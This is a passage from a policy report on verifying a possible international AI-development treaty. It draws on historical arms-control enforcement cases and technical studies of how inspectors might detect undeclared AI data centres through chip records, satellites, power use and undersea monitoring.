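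The agency's director general requests a special inspection and must consult the state concerned. There is no fixed timetable. If the state objects, the board can declare access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the Security Council. FDD says that a state cannot legally refuse a special inspection, but North Korea refused one in 1993.

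The agency had carried out a special inspection in Romania only a year earlier, but at the government's invitation. Romania's new leaders wanted to clear up a small plutonium experiment conducted under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

North Korea began admitting inspectors in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples from its laboratory at Yongbyon suggested several operations over a longer period. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had produced. When inspectors asked to visit, North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme.

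The crisis then moved quickly:

- On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused.
- On 25 February the board, having seen the satellite photographs, gave North Korea a month to comply.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty that obliged it to accept inspections.
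- On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.
- On 11 May the council called on North Korea to reconsider. It imposed no sanctions, and China abstained.

Verification had largely succeeded, since inspectors had found a false declaration within a year and knew where to look for the missing evidence. But North Korea responded to the inspection request by threatening to leave the treaty, and the other governments had not agreed on any response that it feared more than an inspection.

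In June 1993 North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The next year it removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about past plutonium production, and the United States considered both sanctions and air strikes. In October 1994 the two countries agreed to a settlement, the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two power reactors and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first of them was ready. The special inspection would wait until much of the work on the power reactors was complete.

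That inspection never took place. The settlement collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The settlement did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which was a large benefit. But it set a poor precedent for deterrence, because a country that had refused to explain its past plutonium production got fuel and the promise of reactors while keeping the plutonium.

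The IAEA has not requested another special inspection since. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria allowed one visit in 2008 and then refused further access, but the director general never asked for a special inspection. The agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the council took no action.

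Part of the reason may be that the IAEA needed special inspections less often. From 1997, countries could sign an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit a wider range of places at short notice, typically 24 hours, without resorting to a special inspection. Most countries have accepted it, but Syria had not brought it into force, so the agency lacked this access in a country where it particularly needed it.

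### How the Iran snapback reversed the veto

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. UN sanctions normally need nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

Security Council Resolution 2231 solved this by changing what the council would vote on. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the council that Iran was in "significant non-performance". The council then had 30 days to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and if it failed to pass a resolution doing so, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and the other members could not stop it. This mechanism,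 which diplomats called the snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

The United States was the first to try the snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal, in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. No veto could block the mechanism, but 13 of the other 14 Security Council members disputed the US right to use it or refused to support the attempt, and the council took no action. The United States declared that UN sanctions were back in force, but almost every other government ignored them.

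Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the Iran nuclear deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025 to restore UN sanctions. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

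The nine votes would have been just enough to impose sanctions under the Security Council's usual rules, but Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions. The reversal in Resolution 2231 prevented either from doing so, though both refused to recognise the result.

For most of the deal's duration, the threat of snapback didn't keep Iran within the agreed limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit and close to the level used in weapons. But the United States had restored its own severe sanctions in 2018, so Iran had already lost much of what snapback could take away. The European governments also waited six years after the first breaches to use snapback, because they hoped to negotiate and knew they could use it only once.

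### What inspectors knew after the snapback

Inspectors had lost most of their access before the Europeans acted. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States joined the attacks, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. The agency's last estimate, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. The US-funded broadcaster Radio Farda reported that this would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's standard if Iran enriched it further.

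Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began. Libnanews reported that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

The snapback didn't end inspections at once. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on arrangements for resuming them, and by November inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. They were still shut out of the bombed ones. On 20 November the IAEA's board voted 19 to three, with 12 abstentions, to demand information and access without delay. Iran responded by declaring the September arrangements over.

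Another war began on 28 February 2026. In a joint statement quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr power plant since February. By 19 November 2026, the agency had been unable to track the highly enriched uranium for about 18 months and could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. That isn't evidence that Iran did divert it, but inspectors couldn't have told whether it had.

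The effect of the snapback is hard to separate from that of two wars. Iran, Russia and China in effect blame the bombing, saying that full inspections can resume only after attacks and threats against Iran end. The modest return of inspectors in late 2025 also suggests that restored sanctions alone did not close the sites. But the snapback failed to achieve two of the Europeans' stated aims, since Iran neither restored access nor accounted for its uranium.

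### Why automatic powers still depend on choices

Each power left a different step to political choice. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, but any penalty needs a separate agreement. A special inspection needs the accused state's cooperation, and the response to a refusal depends on the Security Council. The snapback's penalty was automatic, but only after a government chose to start the process. In the terms of the earlier models, challenge inspections were meant to raise the chance of detection, and the snapback was meant to raise the chance of a response. None of the three powers made both inspection and penalty automatic, which matters for the draft AI treaties that borrow from them.

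Even an automatic response may be unlikely if governments must first choose to trigger it. In principle, the three European governments could have used the snapback procedure in 2019, but they waited until 2025. A would-be cheater who looked only at the procedure would have wrongly put the probability of a response close to 100% throughout those six years.

The drawbacks of using these powers fell on different parties. A government that requests a challenge inspection has to show evidence, may face inspections in return and could be embarrassed if the team finds nothing. Individual governments avoided most of this with Blix's request because it came from an international official, although it relied on American photographs. But North Korea's refusal publicly showed the limits of the agency's authority. For the Europeans, the main drawback of using the snapback was losing the threat of it,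 which had been their strongest bargaining tool with Iran. The expiry date removed that reason to wait, because they would have lost the threat by late October 2025 anyway.

After the special inspection request failed, governments could threaten North Korea with little except sanctions that China might block and a war that nobody wanted. The snapback restored all the old UN sanctions at once, which similarly left none to threaten in response to a later refusal to admit inspectors. The threat to restart AI development in Gan's model has the same weakness, since carrying it out ends the pause it was meant to protect. A staged response would avoid this problem, as long as the first stage was severe enough to deter violations.

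In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, its first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The sanctions the council had imposed after the last referral were already back in force, and Russia or China could veto any new ones. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reported that when the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, addressed the council in October, Russia and China voted against even putting the subject on the agenda.

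## Historical record: violations that were kept secret

The power to inspect is of little use if no government knows where to send inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a germ weapons programme for about twenty years after signing a treaty against it, and it built an illegal radar in Siberia. Factories in eastern China made a banned gas for about five years before scientists announced that something was wrong. All three violations were eventually discovered, but their consequences differed greatly.

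### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of germ weapons but provides for no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI treaties from older security agreements, notes that members are supposed to deal with suspicions through consultation and cooperation. A member can also complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

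The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and kept developing biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review, describes a vast network of research institutes and production plants. Scientists there spent years trying to create a virus that combined genetic material from two or more organisms.

An early clue came from an accident that started an anthrax outbreak on 2 April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The outbreak lasted six weeks and killed 66 people by the official count, according to HISTORY.com's *Deadly anthrax poison released from Soviet bio-weapons plant* (2009). Other counts range from 64 to 69. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. That October, a newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany reported that an explosion at a military factory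 had released deadly bacteria and killed as many as a thousand people, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. The newspaper was right about the military site but greatly exaggerated the deaths.

American intelligence analysts concluded in 1980 that the anthrax came from weapons work. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some US allies and independent experts had thought the evidence was thin. Their doubts were reasonable, because people can catch anthrax from infected meat and nobody outside the Soviet Union could examine the laboratory. The United States could do little more than repeat its accusation.

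Two scientists who defected from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov, described its size and said that it was still running, which the outbreak could not have shown. In June 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military researchers had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the 1979 outbreak and had blamed it on animals, according to The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research*. American and Russian researchers later interviewed survivors for two years, studied public health records and traced the outbreak to a military facility, The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported.

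In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on steps to end the programme for good. Russia immediately invited American and British officials to tour a laboratory, but they asked for time to prepare, according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1992). There is little documentation of whether Russia kept its side of the agreement, so nobody can say with confidence that it returned to compliance.

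Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, but the Soviet case doesn't show that inspections would have found the programme. They also describe how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, even though Iran was already subject to nuclear inspections. The IAEA could then send inspectors to check the group's claims, and it found Iran in violation. But after Sverdlovsk there were no inspectors to send, and an accurate accusation remained in dispute for 12 years.

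### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed each country to build new large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 the United States detected such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. It was 30 storeys high, so American satellites could see it plainly. The Soviet Union could hide only its purpose, so it said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

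The treaty had a private forum for such questions, the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva. The American representative, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart there that the radar was a violation, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The two governments had settled most earlier questions by agreeing on what disputed terms meant, such as "testing in ABM mode". Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) explains that most of those questions concerned grey areas of the treaty. A dispute over a radar in the wrong place was harder to settle that way.

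Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the commission's role also shrank during Ronald Reagan's first term as president, from 1981 to 1985, and that press stories about Soviet cheating made useful talks there more difficult. Governments can also use a private forum to put off dealing with a complaint. An internal Soviet paper held by the National Security Archive advised leaving several other American accusations out of a summit because the commission could discuss them.

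By August 1988 the United States had spent more than five years asking the Soviet Union to correct the violation, according to a statement by the U.S. government (1988). The United States then warned that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar, and that it might declare a "material breach", which would give it legal grounds to leave the treaty. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Soviet Union still refused.

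The Soviet Union offered several compromises, some before this and some after:

- It halted construction in October 1987 and called this a gesture of goodwill.
- It at first demanded that the United States dismantle radars in Greenland and England in return.
- In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.
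- It proposed turning the site into a space research centre, or letting an international staff run it.
- Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze suggested that experts list the equipment on the site and remove only what the treaty didn't allow, as an American memo published by the State Department describes.

The United States insisted on the complete destruction of the disputed Soviet radar. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* complained that the radar had become a matter of "face", with the Americans set on extracting an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make.

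In September 1989, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised to take down the radar without conditions. That month, Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar after all, and the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation in October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), demolition began in May 1990.

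The United States had known about the radar for six years, so better evidence didn't bring about this change. What the Soviet Union stood to lose probably mattered more. Shevardnadze said that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to a new agreement on strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). In the July 1988 offer, Soviet negotiators had asked for nine or ten more years of American compliance, which showed that they feared an American withdrawal. The threat was credible because the United States had its own reasons to withdraw. Reagan had announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, and the treaty stood in its way. But Gorbachev was also changing Soviet foreign policy in many other ways, and American pressure may have had little effect on an earlier leader.

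### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11 is a chemical once used in refrigerators and to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries had to stop producing CFC-11 and similar chemicals by the mid-1990s, and developing countries by 2010.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had between 2002 and 2012. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024), they estimated that emissions had been about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year higher since 2013, although governments reported almost no production. Montzka's team suspected new production in East Asia.

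The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a British campaign group, then bought chemical samples undercover from Chinese suppliers and tested them. It found CFC-11 in mixtures that factories used to make foam. A permitted substitute had become expensive as China began to phase it out, so some firms secretly went back to the banned gas. The EIA estimated that the industry emitted about 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, close to the scientists' figure.

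At a meeting of the protocol's members that July, China's delegation denounced the report as "baseless accusations". By then its government had started to investigate. From August to October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes in total. In November China acknowledged that its monitoring was extremely weak. It ran a second national campaign in 2019, equipped inspectors with portable detectors and offered rewards to whistleblowers.

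In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest. A 2022 study that the secretariat also describes attributed 86% of the global rise to Asia, with western and tropical Asia probably contributing as well as eastern China.

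Global CFC-11 emissions dropped sharply between 2018 and 2019. By 2021 they were back to their pre-2012 level, and scientists expected no effect on the recovery of the ozone layer. Compliance seems to have returned, but nobody has fully explained where the gas came from. The 29.9 tonnes that inspectors found in 2018 were about 0.3% of the Environmental Investigation Agency's (EIA) lowest estimate for a single year. In a later briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, the EIA said that more than 85% of the companies it surveyed had confirmed using CFC-11, and that Chinese enforcement data still didn't account for the scale of the emissions.

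### Why there was no formal case

A case under the Montreal Protocol's procedure for suspected violations can start in three ways. One government can complain to the secretariat about another, the secretariat can raise a problem it notices itself, or a government can report that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) requires the secretariat to forward a complaint to the accused government within two weeks and gives that government three months to reply. The file must reach the Implementation Committee, a group of ten member governments, within six months of the complaint.

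The committee looks for an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and it can only make recommendations. The full meeting of members decides what to do, and can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and to financial support.

The protocol also bars members from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined. This was once a strong reason to join, but now that every country is a member, it matters only for newer amendments that some governments haven't ratified. The protocol also restricts exports by any member that hasn't managed to end its own production, and it requires members to license imports and exports. None of these trade rules was likely to catch a gas that firms made and used inside one country.

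No government appears to have brought a formal case against China over CFC-11. Yang writes that China avoided "formal attribution and penalty". The procedure was already in use, and the committee had handled its first individual cases in 1995. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Solutions pour lutter contre la production et le commerce illicites* (2022) explains that members had never defined illegal production or treated it as a compliance matter. Because the committee looked only at production that governments declared, and the protocol had no general procedure for checking those declarations, a secret factory was outside the committee's normal work.

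In November 2019, members chose a softer response and adopted *Decision XXXI/3* (Ozone Secretariat), which asked any country that found it had exceeded its limits to explain the circumstances. The decision did not name China. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *31st Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2019) reported that delegates had argued over whether accusing particular countries was constructive. At the same meeting, members elected China to the Implementation Committee for two years.

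This was quick, even if it looks weak. China's national inspections began three months after the *Nature* article, while a formal complaint could have taken six months just to reach the committee. China also faced financial pressure. It was the largest recipient of the protocol's fund for developing countries, and Japan warned in July 2018 that donors might find it hard to maintain their support if production in those countries continued. How much this influenced China is unknown.

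There were no formal complaints or disputes while the gas was secretly entering the atmosphere and the protocol was failing, or later, while China was closing the factories and the protocol was recovering.

Members have improved the system slowly since then. By 2026 governments had reported 31 cases of illegal production or consumption under the 2019 decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That year members were still discussing possible pilot sites for more atmospheric monitoring, the research institute IISD reported. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) points out that nobody independently checks whether a member's licensing system works. Of 100 systems the secretariat reviewed, only 70 explicitly required a licence for exports.

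### How late was too late?

A delay in detection matters only in relation to what the violator can gain in the meantime.

| Violation | When outsiders noticed | Time from then to correction | What the violator had gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | About 7 years after the treaty was signed, through the Sverdlovsk outbreak | 13 years to an admission; full correction unconfirmed | Weapons expertise and a large production network |
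| Krasnoyarsk radar | During construction | 4 years and 3 months to a halt in building; 6 years and 10 months to the start of demolition | An unfinished radar |
| CFC-11 | After about 5 years | About 1 year to a sharp fall in emissions | Cheaper foam for the firms involved |

The germ weapons programme is the clearest failure, because the Soviet Union had the capability it wanted long before anyone could prove a violation. The CFC-11 emissions also went unnoticed for years, but the ozone layer recovers over decades, and five years of extra emissions did little lasting damage. Only the radar was found before it could be useful, and even a finished radar would have been just one part of a missile defence that would have taken the Soviet Union many more years to build.

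All of these timetables would be too slow for an AI pause like the one in Gan's model, where the response window starts at 12 months and then shrinks. Detecting a violation after five years would be far too late. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a more useful warning because it was detected early and the response was still slow. More than four years passed before the Soviet Union stopped building it, mainly because the remedy required Soviet agreement. A government could respond to a violation of an AI pause much sooner by restarting its own AI programme, which wouldn't require the violator's agreement. But if the treaty's remedy were to close the secret laboratory or delete its models, the other side would depend on the violator's cooperation, as the United States did at Krasnoyarsk.

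### What helped, and how far AI is similar

The rise in CFC-11 emissions was unusually hard to explain away. Old foam and refrigerators still leak some of the gas, but the protocol's technical panel judged new, unreported production to be the most likely cause, as Dialogue Earth reported. The panel did not say who was responsible. At Sverdlovsk, experts could believe an innocent explanation. AI development is more like the radar case. Outsiders have a fair chance of seeing a large data centre, but one that violates an agreement looks the same as a lawful one, so the dispute would be about its purpose.

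It also helped that scientists outside the Chinese government ran the measuring stations and published their results, so no intelligence agency had to reveal a source. China praised the *Nature* article even while it attacked the EIA's report. Commercial satellites could similarly help find AI data centres, but no outside instrument can yet measure how capable a hidden model is, and improvements in training methods may leave no physical trace.

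In 2018, Chinese delegates suggested that scientists should warn the countries concerned before publishing, so that those countries could act sooner. This makes sense when companies are breaking the rules without their government's knowledge, as seems to have happened with CFC-11. But a government that is behind the violation could use the warning to hide the evidence. For an AI treaty, it would therefore be safer to secure satellite images or chip records before asking a rival about a suspicious site.

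The CFC-11 violation was also easier to correct because the violators were small foam manufacturers, and the Chinese government gave up little by acting against them. Chayes and Chayes thought help and consultation could fix this kind of violation. The Soviet germ programme, by contrast, was deliberate state policy, and 12 years of accusations did not end it. A Chinese or American company that broke an AI treaty acting on its own might resemble the foam manufacturers, but a secret military training run would be more like the Soviet programme.

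AI violations are the hardest to undo. Workers can demolish a radar, and emissions stop when a factory closes. A laboratory can destroy its anthrax, but its scientists still know how to make more. If a developer deletes a trained AI model, its engineers keep their knowledge, and somebody may also have kept a copy of the model. An inspector could confirm that a data centre had shut down without learning whether the model still existed.

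Insiders could help to expose a secret AI project, since it would need skilled staff, some of whom might leave or talk. But the Soviet programme also employed many people and stayed largely hidden for years.

### The violations nobody found

These cases are in the historical record because somebody discovered them, and the record omits any violations that stayed hidden. Everard quotes the American defence analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Two of the three cases were confirmed only because the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed. Without Yeltsin's admission and the Russian health records, the Sverdlovsk accusation might still be disputed.

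This makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose every hidden violation has a 10% chance of discovery each year, so that discovery takes ten years on average. Someone who looks back after ten years will know about 65% of the violations. Those will have taken an average of only 4.6 years to find, because the average leaves out the violations that are still hidden.

For the same reason, physical traces may look more common than they are. If half of all violations leave a trace and outsiders find 80% of those, but only 10% of the rest, then eight out of nine known violations will have left a trace.

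## Technical studies: finding undeclared compute

A hidden AI data centre leaves more traces than a hidden germ laboratory. Somebody has to make its chips, sell them, house them, power them and cool them, and outsiders might notice any of these steps. But most of these traces become fainter as the site gets smaller, so the chance of finding a violation depends heavily on how much compute it needs.

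Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common type of AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the control of AI chips into three jobs. Inspectors have to prevent violations at known sites, make sure new chips go only to those sites, and find the chips already elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring known sites and tracking new chips feasible even under a strict limit. If inspectors can't tell what a known site is being used for, they can shut it down. If governments can't track new chips, they can halt production, because only a few firms make the most advanced chips, the memory that goes with them and the machines that print them. Finding hidden chips has no such fallback, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

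If governments track every new chip, the only undeclared chips left to find are those hidden before the agreement began. That stock can only shrink as chips break down.

### Chip records

Koopmanschap and Barten cite two 2025 counts by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. It located the buildings that housed about three million (15% of the total).

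The other 17 million chips were not located, but that doesn't mean anyone hid them. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers only the world's largest AI sites, so most chips in smaller buildings were outside the search. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* says that sites below 100 MW may never appear in the news, although together they could hold a lot of compute. Companies also keep projects quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* mentions that Meta has worked through a holding company called Wildcat LLC.

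A treaty would require owners to declare their chips, and they would presumably declare most of the 17 million. The concern is the number of chips that factories have made but owners have neither declared nor shown to be broken. Nobody can measure that number before a treaty exists.

However, a chip with a known owner may still be hidden, because a company could buy chips openly and install them in a secret building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million of the 4.5 million chips without a confirmed owner, and they treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit holds only if the owners of the traced chips are honest about where they put them.

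Sales records get less reliable each time a chip changes hands. American exporters must trace the final user, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement when chips pass through resellers and distributors. FDD (2026) reports a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese firms have subsidiaries, but says it is unclear how many chips those firms obtained this way.

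Buyers sometimes reveal their chip purchases in public documents. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of purchasing documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military was acquiring advanced American chips. A secret project would be unlikely to publish such documents.

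Small errors in the records also matter. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough to fill 20 sites of 10,000 chips each.

### Satellite images and heat

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images and public filings also indicate a site's approximate size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that one Google site runs on 237 MW and has the computing power of about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that very large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, so analysts have many chances to photograph the work.

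Heat shows whether a finished building is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a new 50 MW building whose rooftop cooling units were all cold, so it wasn't operating yet. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring. The building was in the United States, and a rival country could keep drones out of its airspace, but it couldn't stop satellites from passing overhead.

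Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this figure on one open-source analysis, Joshua Clymer's 2025 program for identifying data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW.

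Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres but usually has large cooling towers or chillers. Among US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, 3% have a cooling tower. The country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so a search for cooling towers alone would turn up well over 100,000. Analysts would have to look for cooling equipment that is too big for its building, and then check each candidate some other way.

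Whether smaller sites matter depends on where a treaty sets its training limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a certain number of calculations, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ depending on the proposal. The training times below assume that each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
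|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or rows of cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A single site below 10 MW would need at least eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably too slow to be worthwhile. But a site with 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and satellites would probably miss the building.

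The limit would also have to come down over time, because better algorithms need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds every year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁴ in just over six years. Better chips cause a related problem, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing power. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by late 2028. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would have the computing power of about 23,000 H100s, compared with 8,400 at Omaha's present ratio.

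*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes more hopefully that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years. This conclusion is compatible with the argument in *How to Catch a GPU* as long as dangerous AI still needs a large data centre.

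All these size limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect sites near the upper end of that range to be difficult to hide.

### Power records and other signals

A data centre draws a lot of electricity day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors could therefore use electricity companies' records to look for suspicious buildings. But smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Inspectors would also need the electricity companies' cooperation, and they would miss a site that generated its own power.

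Intercepted communications are of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and little of it has to leave. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help with underground sites, but they only work from nearby, which makes them suitable for confirming a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

Using these methods together makes an undeclared site more likely to be found. If satellite images had a 60% chance of exposing a site and power records had a 50% chance, using both would give an 80% chance, provided they failed independently. A state that tried to evade one method would probably try to evade the other too, so the real figure would be lower.

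### Data centres under the sea

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) ask whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100s on the seabed and whether anyone would find out.

An underwater site with 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 sealed pods. Nobody is known to have built one close to that size. Microsoft kept 864 servers, which used 240 kW, on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander runs small commercial modules off Hainan.

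Existing undersea cables could carry the power, and seawater would provide the cooling. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour, and technicians on land fix many of these faults by hand. Microsoft's underwater servers failed about an eighth as often as servers on land, but Teague and colleagues don't expect the optical links between chips to benefit in the same way. A state could install many spare parts, but this would add expense and delay.

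Once such a site was running, its heat would be hard to detect. The rise in water temperature is roughly the heat released divided by the product of the water's heat capacity, the current's speed, the site's width and the depth over which the water mixes. For a 200 MW site 100 metres wide, with a mixing depth of 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the rise to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In nearly still water the rise would be between 0.7 and 2.4°C, so heat is a useful clue only in calm or very shallow places.

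The transformers would also hum. Teague and colleagues estimate that underwater microphones could detect the hum from about 5 to 20 km away, so they would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar sound. The estimate is also rough, because its stated margin of error is 15 decibels either way, enough to change the detection range tenfold in the formula used.

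Outsiders have a better chance of noticing the construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Satellites can track those ships and monitor the shipyards able to build the pods. A state could avoid this monitoring by finishing the work before a treaty began, but ships would keep returning to the same spot for repairs.

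Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would probably prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building on land. This is only partly reassuring for a treaty's inspectors, because nobody has studied those more likely hiding places in the same detail.

### Small experiments and the people who run them

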